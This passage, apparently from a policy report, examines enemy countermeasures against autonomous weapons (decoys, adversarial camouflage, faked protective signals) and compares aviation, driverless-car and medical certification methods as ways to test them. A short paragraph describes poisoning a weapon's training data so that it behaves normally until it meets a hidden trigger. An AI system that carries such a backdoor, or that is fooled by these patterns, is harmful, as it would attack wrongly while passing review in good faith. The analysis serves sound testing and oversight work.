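A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon miss, hold fire or attack the wrong thing. It differs from bad weather and other natural changes in conditions because the enemy looks for the cases in which the weapon fails and makes them common. Snow may confuse a drone, but it won't fall more often as a result. Soldiers who notice that drones ignore trucks under a certain kind of netting, however, will put that netting on every truck they have.

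### Average error and enemy-chosen error

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 0.6 percent of the ordinary civilian vehicles it meets, but 20 percent of civilian trucks with camouflage-patterned tarpaulins. If such trucks make up 2 percent of the vehicles in the test, the weapon's overall error rate is

0.98 × 0.006 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose the enemy gives free tarpaulins to farmers until half the civilian vehicles in the area have one. The error rate becomes

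0.5 × 0.006 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.103, or about 10 percent.

The weapon now makes ten times as many wrongful attacks, even though the software is the same and the testers did nothing wrong. An enemy who controls which kinds of cases the weapon faces can raise its error rate to that of its worst kind, here 20 percent, however good the average was.

Like the snow in the earlier example, the tarpaulins can reverse a comparison with soldiers. If soldiers wrongly attack 2 percent of ordinary vehicles and 5 percent of those with tarpaulins, their overall error rate rises only from about 2.1 to 3.5 percent.

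Testers who expect a clever enemy therefore need a low error rate for every kind of case. Testing 50 kinds of vehicle, with 299 error-free trials each, takes 14,950 trials. Weighting hard cases by how often they occur no longer saves trials, because the enemy decides how often they occur. Testers also have to think of the kinds the enemy might use. If one vehicle in 10,000 is of a kind that the weapon always gets wrong, a random sample of 1,000 vehicles has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and the enemy needs to find only one such kind.

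### What the enemy wants the weapon to do

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, sorts countermeasures by what the enemy hopes to gain. The enemy may want the weapon to waste its shots, to hold fire, or to attack protected people or its own side.

Shooting a wooden tank costs the attacker money, but it is not a wrongful attack because the law doesn't protect decoys. The danger is to people nearby. Kwik points out that an enemy who wants the attacker to waste shots may not care whether the weapon hits a bus or a tree. In the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence to divert its bombs from military targets, and some of the bombs fell on civilian neighbourhoods.

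A weapon that holds fire fails to attack real targets. This makes it less useful but does not make it worse than soldiers at sparing civilians. If its owner responds by making it less cautious, it may still carry out wrongful attacks.

The third aim matters most for parity, because every success is a wrongful attack. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle that a Google image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90 percent certainty, from almost any angle. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, describes a fictional massacre based on this result. A market vendor in an occupied town hands out such turtles, and the occupier's automatic guns shoot dozens of villagers carrying them home, though a human sentry would have seen that they were toys. The occupier then withdraws all its guns, as the enemy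 intended. Kwik adds that causing one specific error is harder than causing just any error, so this kind of countermeasure is probably the most difficult to carry out.

In Kwik's legal analysis, the side that handed out the turtles used its opponent's guns to attack the villagers. That matters in court, but a comparison with soldiers should still count the deaths as errors by the guns, since soldiers guarding the same road might not have fired.

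### Pretending to be protected

Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses. But Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by leading them to believe that the law protects their attacker and then betraying that belief. Fighters commit perfidy if they pretend to be civilians or to surrender so they can get close and open fire.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that an enemy can commit perfidy against a program, though this isn't obvious because a program has no beliefs. They imagine a convoy of robot vehicles that broadcasts medical codes. The defender's system classifies the convoy as protected and holds fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones. In their view, this is perfidy because the false signal made the system do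 what the law required and the enemy exploited that to kill people.

They also warn that the more reliably a weapon respects protective signals, the easier it is to exploit. If the law allowed enemies to fake these signals, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore them. They may have that reason anyway, since an enemy can break the law. A weapon that spares a false ambulance only misses a target, but if its owner then makes it more willing to fire on ambulances, it will attack real ones. Soldiers who have been ambushed from an ambulance may also become quicker to shoot at the next one. A fair trial would show false ambulances to both weapons and soldiers, then count how many real ones each attacks.

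### What decoys did to human crews in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, and people chose the targets. A NATO pilot's account (NDU Press, 2019) describes decoys multiplying as the war went on. Yugoslav troops also drove from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade aircraft to attack.

On 10 June the Pentagon said 122 tanks, 222 armoured personnel carriers and 454 artillery pieces and mortars had been destroyed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. NATO then sent 35 experts to visit 429 locations and interview witnesses. The Independent reported their conclusions about 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

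| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 |
| Accepted on evidence from other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO counted the first two rows, 93 strikes, as successful. It also claimed 153 successful strikes on armoured personnel carriers but had found only 12 wrecks, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. NATO said the Yugoslav army had towed the other wrecks away.

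Others thought the true figures were much lower. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, described an internal US Air Force document, obtained by *Newsweek*, that listed 58 accurate strikes where NATO had confirmed 744. The Air Force's defenders replied in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that the document was a working draft from one part of the survey. A critic objected in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survey team had made a case for only 77 of the 93 strikes, and had reached 93 by counting some multiple hits as separate kills.

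The survey identified only nine strikes on decoys in Kosovo, or 5 percent of the strikes claimed, though the campaign is often cited as a triumph of decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent. The true figure for human crews could be anywhere in that range, so it is a poor baseline for judging machines.

### Marines against a person detector

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story of people evading a military detector. A team from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot's software to detect people, using Marines as examples. According to Business Insider, the team then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

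Marines fooled a DARPA robot by not looking like the walking people its software had learned to recognise. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way. Another held branches from a fir tree and "walked like a fir tree", in the words quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, says that the Marines worked this out in a day.

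This is an anecdote about one early system, and the robot erred by missing targets, not by making wrongful attacks. Current detectors may well do better. But the Marines didn't need to know how the software worked, and in one day they found weaknesses that six days of training had not removed.

### Camouflage made for machines

Researchers have since designed patterns to hide people and vehicles from detectors. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made clothing meant to hide a person from drones. In computer tests against eight detectors, the best version escaped detection between 40 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the detector. A version designed against a different detector escaped detection 14 to 79 percent of the time. How well the clothing works therefore depends on which software its designers designed it against, and an enemy may not have the weapon's software unless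 it captures one of the weapons.

Yan and colleagues also filmed someone wearing the clothing outdoors from a drone, and reported that it still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed. But when designing the clothing, they simulated cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, and many drones look down much more steeply.

*AdvTiles* (2026) found that people in specially designed camouflage evaded a detector more than 90 percent of the time from most angles in real indoor and outdoor scenes. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so testers who dressed their mock enemy in standard uniforms would have missed the weakness. The patterns don't have to look strange. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) keeps to the limited range of colours that armies use, and people judged the vehicle designs in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through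 Controllable Image Editing* (2026) stealthier than earlier ones.

Patterns on vehicles seen from above have done worse in physical tests. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a decal, stuck it on two model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. In the 21 pairs of pictures taken within the intended range of heights, the decal never hid a vehicle. By the clean-record formula used earlier for weapons, that result rules out a success rate above 13.3 percent, but not the 12.1 percent predicted in simulation, so the trial was too small to show that the decal fails.

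In simulation, the decal's success against one program fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres, because fine detail blurs with distance. Shrestha and colleagues also found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from covering part of the vehicle, whatever the pattern. Two earlier studies they cite also found these attacks much harder in the physical world, but another reported that they worked with patterns placed on and near real cars.

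These experiments measured how often detectors missed people and vehicles. They give armies good reason to expect that enemies can make some weapons hold fire, at least at close range. They didn't test whether a pattern could make a weapon mistake a school bus for a tank.

### Wooden launchers and striped trucks in Ukraine

In summer 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. They could look identical to real launchers through the cameras of Russian drones, and within a few weeks they had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles, according to a *Washington Post* article carried by Press Herald. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million per missile, and quotes a US diplomat who said Russia had claimed to hit more launchers than the United States had sent.

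Russia uses decoys on a large scale too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites reports that unarmed decoys made up half the drones in some Russian swarms. The decoys carry a reflector that makes them look like armed drones on radar. Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in their success. But Maurin acknowledges that their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis and has not been observed.

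Some newer countermeasures seem intended to fool software. In late May 2026 pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks with zebra stripes, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Ukraine had started hunting trucks with the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI to find targets. In November, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian troops were placing mannequins in military gear beside roads. Analysts at the Telegram channel that published footage of the mannequins thought they were probably meant to fool drones that choose targets themselves.

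It is unclear whether the Hornet is such a drone. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says it can select its own target. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

No one has published figures on whether the zebra stripes on Russian vehicles work. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that they make trucks look unlike anything in the software's training pictures. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in Oddity Central's *Russia Uses WWI-Era Zebra Camouflage to Protect Its Vehicles* promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". Both could be right if human operators spot the trucks that the software misses.

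The stripes could endanger civilians indirectly, because civilian and military vehicles share the roads where Ukraine hunts trucks. Suppose a drone gives every truck a score and attacks those above a threshold. Stripes lower the scores of military trucks, so many escape. The drone's owner can lower the threshold to catch them again, but more civilian trucks will then be above it. If the share of civilian trucks above the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2 percent, drones that meet 1,000 civilian trucks will attack 20 instead of 5. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warned RFE/RL of a similar danger in training, where software that learns to recognise military buses must not start including school buses.

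### How fast test results expire

On 17 April, Euromaidan Press (2026) described the Hornet as a recent addition to Ukraine's arsenal. The striped trucks appeared about six weeks later, and a truck with a swirling pattern followed within days. One Ukrainian company was even quicker, building its wooden HIMARS shortly before the army received the first real launcher.

Testing a weapon takes longer than repainting its targets. Humphreys expects that each new paint scheme would require retraining the weapon on thousands of pictures, after which the enemy could repaint again. The retrained weapon would then need new trials. At 20 realistic encounters a day, 299 error-free trials take 15 days, and a comparison with soldiers that needs 1,800 trials on each side takes 90 days.

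If the enemy changes its countermeasures every C days and testing takes T days, the weapon has an up-to-date test result for this share of the time:

1 − T/C if T is less than C, and otherwise zero

If the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 42 days, the 15-day test gives an up-to-date result 64 percent of the time. The 90-day comparison with soldiers never does, because the enemy changes its methods twice before it ends. Using six test ranges could shorten the comparison to 15 days. But these figures leave out the time needed to notice the countermeasure, photograph it and retrain the software, as well as any new approval the Pentagon's rules require when expected countermeasures change substantially. Noticing can take a long time. Pictures of Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings puzzled observers in 2023, but a US Central Command official did not publicly describe the tyres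 as a way to confuse computer vision until 2024.

Tests of wrongful attacks stay valid for longer. Stripes on Russian trucks don't change how an unmodified drone treats a bus, so the results hold until the owner retrains the drone or lowers its threshold for attacking. An army could preserve its evidence of parity with soldiers by leaving the software alone and letting the striped trucks escape. Few commanders would accept that for long, so in practice a claim of parity needs a date and a list of the countermeasures tested.

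### People are fooled too

The missiles that hit wooden launchers and the bombs that fell on decoys in Kosovo show that people have made these mistakes too, and they still do. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons placed in plain view near well-hidden real ones to distract human drone operators. A comparison needs to establish whether people and machines fail equally often and on the same things.

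King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, showed people and several kinds of image-recognition program the same objects, partly hidden behind bars. The 165 people were right 93.0 percent of the time with no bars, 87.4 percent with black bars and 85.5 percent with bars in the colours of the background. Most transformers, a newer type of program, also made more errors with background colours than with black. Older convolutional networks did worst with black bars. The people's scores can't be compared with the programs' scores, because the people only had to say whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, while the programs chose from 1,000 labels. But a disguise that works well on people can evidently work poorly on some machines, and vice versa.

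*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) bears more directly on wrongful attacks. People also had trouble seeing the camouflaged objects that its program missed, but they could easily tell when the program had reported an object where there was only background. The paper describes examples of this without giving a count, and the pictures didn't show a battlefield. If the pattern holds for weapons, machines and soldiers would miss similar targets, but machines would raise false alarms that soldiers would reject, and false alarms lead to wrongful attacks.

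### Better sensors, mock enemies and quick updates

Several sensors are harder to deceive than one. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's government says its AI-guided long-range drones tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat. If a decoy had a 20 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it would pass all three only 0.8 percent of the time. But a good decoy-maker tries to defeat all the checks at once. The Modern War Institute says Ukrainian teams stay near their fake air defence batteries and move the radar and launchers to make the site look active.

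Adding sensors also does more to help armies avoid wasting missiles on decoys than to protect civilians. Checks of shape, texture and heat can distinguish a real truck from an inflatable copy, but they can't show whether the truck belongs to an army or a farmer.

A test team can play the enemy, as the Marines did, and this is probably the best way to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. Failing to find any is weaker evidence, because the team's attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy will try. So 299 failed attempts don't rule out a 1 percent error rate in war. The team may also be bad at the job. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked one of their programs in simulation, they succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, hardly more often than with an ordinary decal, and the program looked almost immune. After they corrected faults in their method, they succeeded 5.9 percent of the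 time.

Developers can also update weapons quickly. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine adapts continuously to new Russian camouflage, and Maurin accepts that software trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to recognise it. These updates help most to reduce wasted shots, because a destroyed or captured decoy gives developers a reliable example. After an attack on a civilian truck, they get no such example unless someone reaches the site and reports what was hit.

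Frequent updates also give the enemy a way to tamper with a weapon's program. Kwik describes poisoning, in which an enemy plants misleading examples in the data from which a program learns. The program can then behave normally until it meets a trigger the enemy has chosen, so a state could review the weapon in good faith and approve it. Testers would see the fault only if one of their trials contained the trigger, and every weapon that received the update would have the same fault.

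## What aviation, car and medical safety certification can offer

Like armies, aviation, road and medical regulators have to approve machines that can kill people by mistake. They have done so for decades, and all of them now have to deal with software that learns from examples. Much of their work is certification, in which a responsible body formally finds that a product meets a stated standard. The American driverless taxi operator Waymo has also published data showing that its cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but no army has published anything comparable about a weapon.

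### Tracing aircraft software back to its requirements

American and European regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Developers grade each function by the harm its failure could do, from Level A, which could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, which wouldn't affect safety. They then write detailed requirements and code for each function, and keep a record that links every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it.

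Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft descends below 800 feet with its wheels up. An inspector can find and read the few lines of code that do this, and check that testers tried 799 and 801 feet. Developers must justify or remove any line that serves no requirement. The standard concentrates on how people develop the software because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

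Tracing shows only that the code meets its requirements. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous.

Requirements cannot be traced to lines of code in the same way with machine learning, because training pictures take the place of detailed requirements and no single line of code recognises a tank. An inspector cannot learn how the system recognises one by reading any of the millions of numbers set in training. Testing every line of code also proves little, because the same lines run for every picture and a single picture may be enough to run them all.

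The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers would have to show that their training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the trained program performs well on separate data. The agency's 2024 guidance covers programs that assist people or share tasks with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposals for comment.

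Two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, have worked on a joint standard for learned functions since 2019. They began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE scheduled for mid-2027 a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The first version of the standard would probably not be enough for a drone that had learned its tactics this way.

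### Hazards, limits and written arguments for cars

Car engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason, then rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could recover. Worse ratings lead to stricter development rules. They also consider hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. For a driverless car, they define an operating envelope, such as city streets without snow.

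The developer then has to argue that all this is enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case for a weapon might claim that a drone will hardly ever attack a bus in farmland by day. Three smaller claims could support this: the drone stays over farmland, it recognises buses, and engineers test every update before use. The evidence that it recognises buses could be 2,995 error-free trials and reasons to think that the buses in those trials resemble the ones in the war zone. A critic can easily see that those reasons are the weak point. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so assessors still have to judge whether the argument is good enough.

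International rules now use the same approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a data recorder in every vehicle, and continuous monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, also lists a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

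UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later. But the forum adopted two regulations, and one of them, the global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

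The car rules legally require automated cars to perform as well as a competent human driver, while the Pentagon's directive sets no equivalent requirement for weapons. The United States supported the car rules. Less than three months later, American and Russian diplomats got a much weaker requirement deleted from the Geneva text, that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably.

### How Waymo compared its cars with human drivers

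By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
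| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent, and those that injured cyclists by 86 percent.

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers used the records for passenger vehicles in the areas where its cars operate, excluding freeways. These records weren't directly comparable with Waymo's. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, at first including trivial scrapes, while people often don't report even crashes that hurt someone. The researchers therefore concentrated on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which both sets of records show. They also assumed that police never hear of 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes, so they counted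 every 68 on record as 100.

The researchers also gave each district the same weight in the human figures as it has in Waymo's mileage, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Across the United States, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the first number with a count of Waymo's crashed vehicles would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

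Finally, there were enough crashes to compare. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and the expected number was nearly nine, the difference would still be large. There is too little data to compare deaths alone, and Waymo doesn't yet do so. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths, but at the national rate they used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance.

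### An independent check, and what the benchmark changes

The crash reports and Waymo's mileage are public, so others can check the result. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method. They read company reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and excluded about a quarter, mostly because these weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the rest to the police.

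By this count, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The method depends on judgement, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how many crashes people hide. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo, because no other company published adequate mileage figures and no national rule required companies to do so.

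The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90 percent below its benchmark but only about 64 percent below the corrected one. Waymo does better on either comparison, but if its advantage had been small, the choice of benchmark could have determined whether it did better than human drivers.

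Both studies compare Waymo with actual drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. In simulations, Waymo has also used a tougher standard, a sober driver who is always watching the danger, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. Anyone comparing a weapon's combat record with that of the competent and conscientious soldier whom Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would face the same problem, because armies don't record which of their soldiers were rested and calm.

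Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. That can't explain the whole difference, because airbags open in empty cars too, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by just as much.

### A good average and a bad month

Waymo's figures leave out freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt at the construction site. Waymo then stopped its freeway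 service everywhere; in California, this was the second stop that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

School buses were a problem on ordinary streets as well. That month the federal regulator began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It is investigating whether a 2025 software recall fixed the fault (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

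This is consistent with the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, because a machine can be much better than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. The average doesn't show where those mistakes happen. The figures also pool many versions of the software, because each version alone would have too few crashes to compare. They show that Waymo has done well so far, but each new version still needs its own approval.

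Waymo approves its driverless cars using simulation, track tests, trials with a person at the wheel and a safety case. It could show that the cars were safer than human drivers only after they had driven among the public. An army that followed the same order would learn whether its weapon chose targets as well as soldiers do only by using it in a war.

### Medical devices that learn

Medical researchers try to get much of their evidence before a product goes on sale. In a clinical trial, they state in advance what they will measure and what result counts as success. If they are comparing two treatments, they usually assign patients at random, so the groups differ only by chance. Patients agree to take part after hearing the risks, and an independent committee can stop the trial if too many come to harm.

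The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also applied this approach to AI. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects eye damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The developers had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. Specialists at a separate reading centre used better images to determine which patients had the damage. The program identified about 87 percent of those patients and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others, both above the minimums set before the trial. Many other AI devices reach the market without such a trial, because their makers need only show that the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

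Updates cause the same difficulty for medical software as for weapons. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve certain changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

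With such a plan, an army could respond quickly to new camouflage. The plan might let engineers retrain a drone on pictures of striped trucks, provided that the new version passed 299 encounters with civilian vehicles without an error. It might forbid them to add a new type of target or to lower the drone's threshold for attacking. These terms would be much clearer than the Pentagon's rule that "substantial" changes need new approval.

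Frequent updates would still weaken the test, because each new version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Engineers would also learn what was in the test unless somebody else kept it secret and changed it regularly.

After a medical device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and the agency publishes many of these reports. Doctors and patients miss some harms and don't report others, but the patient or family usually knows who provided the treatment and where to complain.

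### What a war zone lacks

Collecting enough data is less of an obstacle for weapons than Waymo's mileage suggests. Waymo needed so many miles because serious crashes are rare. If soldiers wrongly attacked 2 percent of the protected people they encountered, they would make 58 such errors in 2,900 encounters. A drone in daily use could reach 2,900 encounters in a long war, though an anti-ship missile might not reach that many in decades.

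Waymo can also find out what happened in a crash, because crashes leave damaged cars, injured people, witnesses and often a police report. Eye specialists can re-examine a patient to check a diagnosis. After a strike, investigators can tell whether a burnt-out vehicle was a tank or a bus, but they often can't tell whether a man killed while talking on his phone was a legitimate target. Where fighting continues, they may not be able to reach the place at all.

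Even when failures are recorded, somebody has to release the records. Car companies must report crashes to the government, even embarrassing ones. The reports that Teoh and colleagues read had many deletions, but anyone could obtain them. Armies, however, have good reasons to hide how and where a weapon fails, because an enemy could use the information. They could give full reports to a body with security clearance, but outsiders would then have to trust that body.

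A regulator must also be able to refuse approval. California did so with Waymo, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee records that another company, Cruise, lost its permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator. One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company had failed to report the crash fully. Pentagon officials can also refuse a weapon, but they work for the department that wants it, and the deputy secretary can waive their review in an emergency.

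Streets are also fairly stable. Even temporary roadworks caused problems for Waymo, but the traffic in Phoenix next month will be much like the traffic this month, so a past record can predict the near future. In Ukraine, by contrast, the appearance of military trucks changed within weeks of a new drone's arrival.

The most important difference is that enemies try to fool weapons, while hardly anyone tries to make a Waymo car injure people or an eye scanner miss signs of diabetes. An average crash rate or trial result can become meaningless when an enemy chooses the cases, as with the farmers' tarpaulins. Aviation and car companies defend against hackers, but they don't expect their crash statistics to predict what a hacker will achieve.

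Finally, a trial of an autonomous weapon would expose civilians to it without their consent. Patients can refuse to join a medical trial, and passengers can take another taxi. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with Waymo's cars, but they can complain, sue and vote for the politicians who oversee its permits. Civilians under attack from a foreign army can do none of these things. They didn't consent to human soldiers either, and a safer weapon would benefit them, but the trial is needed because nobody yet knows whether the weapon is safer. Emergency medicine sometimes tests treatments on unconscious patients, but only under independent oversight and if the treatment might help them directly. An army testing a weapon would not be acting mainly in the civilians' interests, and it would usually have no independent overseer.

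These differences affect some tools much more than others.

| Tool | Use for weapons | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | Boundaries, time limits and abort commands written as ordinary code | Can't show that learned software recognises a bus |
| Hazard analysis and operating envelope | Finding dangerous situations and keeping the weapon out of them | The enemy can create new hazards inside the envelope |
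| Assurance case | Making each assumption visible to critics | Can't supply missing evidence |
| Controlled trial | Comparing machines and soldiers on tanks, buses and staged surrenders | Can't reproduce every trick, or fighters who look like civilians |
| Pre-agreed change plan | Fixing tests and limits for updates in advance | Needs fresh, secret tests |
| Comparison of field records | Targets that investigators can identify afterwards | Comes after people have died, and may not predict the next phase of the war |

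The first five tools can make a weapon safer or a claim about it clearer. Only a controlled trial or a comparison of field records could show that the weapon chooses targets as well as soldiers do, and both methods work best for equipment.

### Britain's attempt at military assurance

Britain's Ministry of Defence included some of these methods in its rules for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. The rules apply across the armed forces and cover weapons. Project teams must plan from the start how they will show that a system is dependable. They must manage the quality of their data, test the system for its intended use, assess ethical as well as safety risks, and keep checking the system in service. Designated senior officers are responsible for making sure this happens.

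The document covers the whole life of a system, including the data that DO-178C was never designed for. But it instructs the ministry's own staff and, like the Pentagon's directive, doesn't set a common error rate for weapons or require a weapon to perform as well as soldiers before it is approved.

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority, which can restrict or stop military flying. The authority is still part of the Ministry of Defence, but it shows that armed forces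 can accept a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

### Certifying weapons instead of banning them

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants autonomous weapons to be certified rather than banned. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for Technology and Society, she argues that "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners want, is ill-defined and often illusory. People under time pressure make terrible mistakes. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

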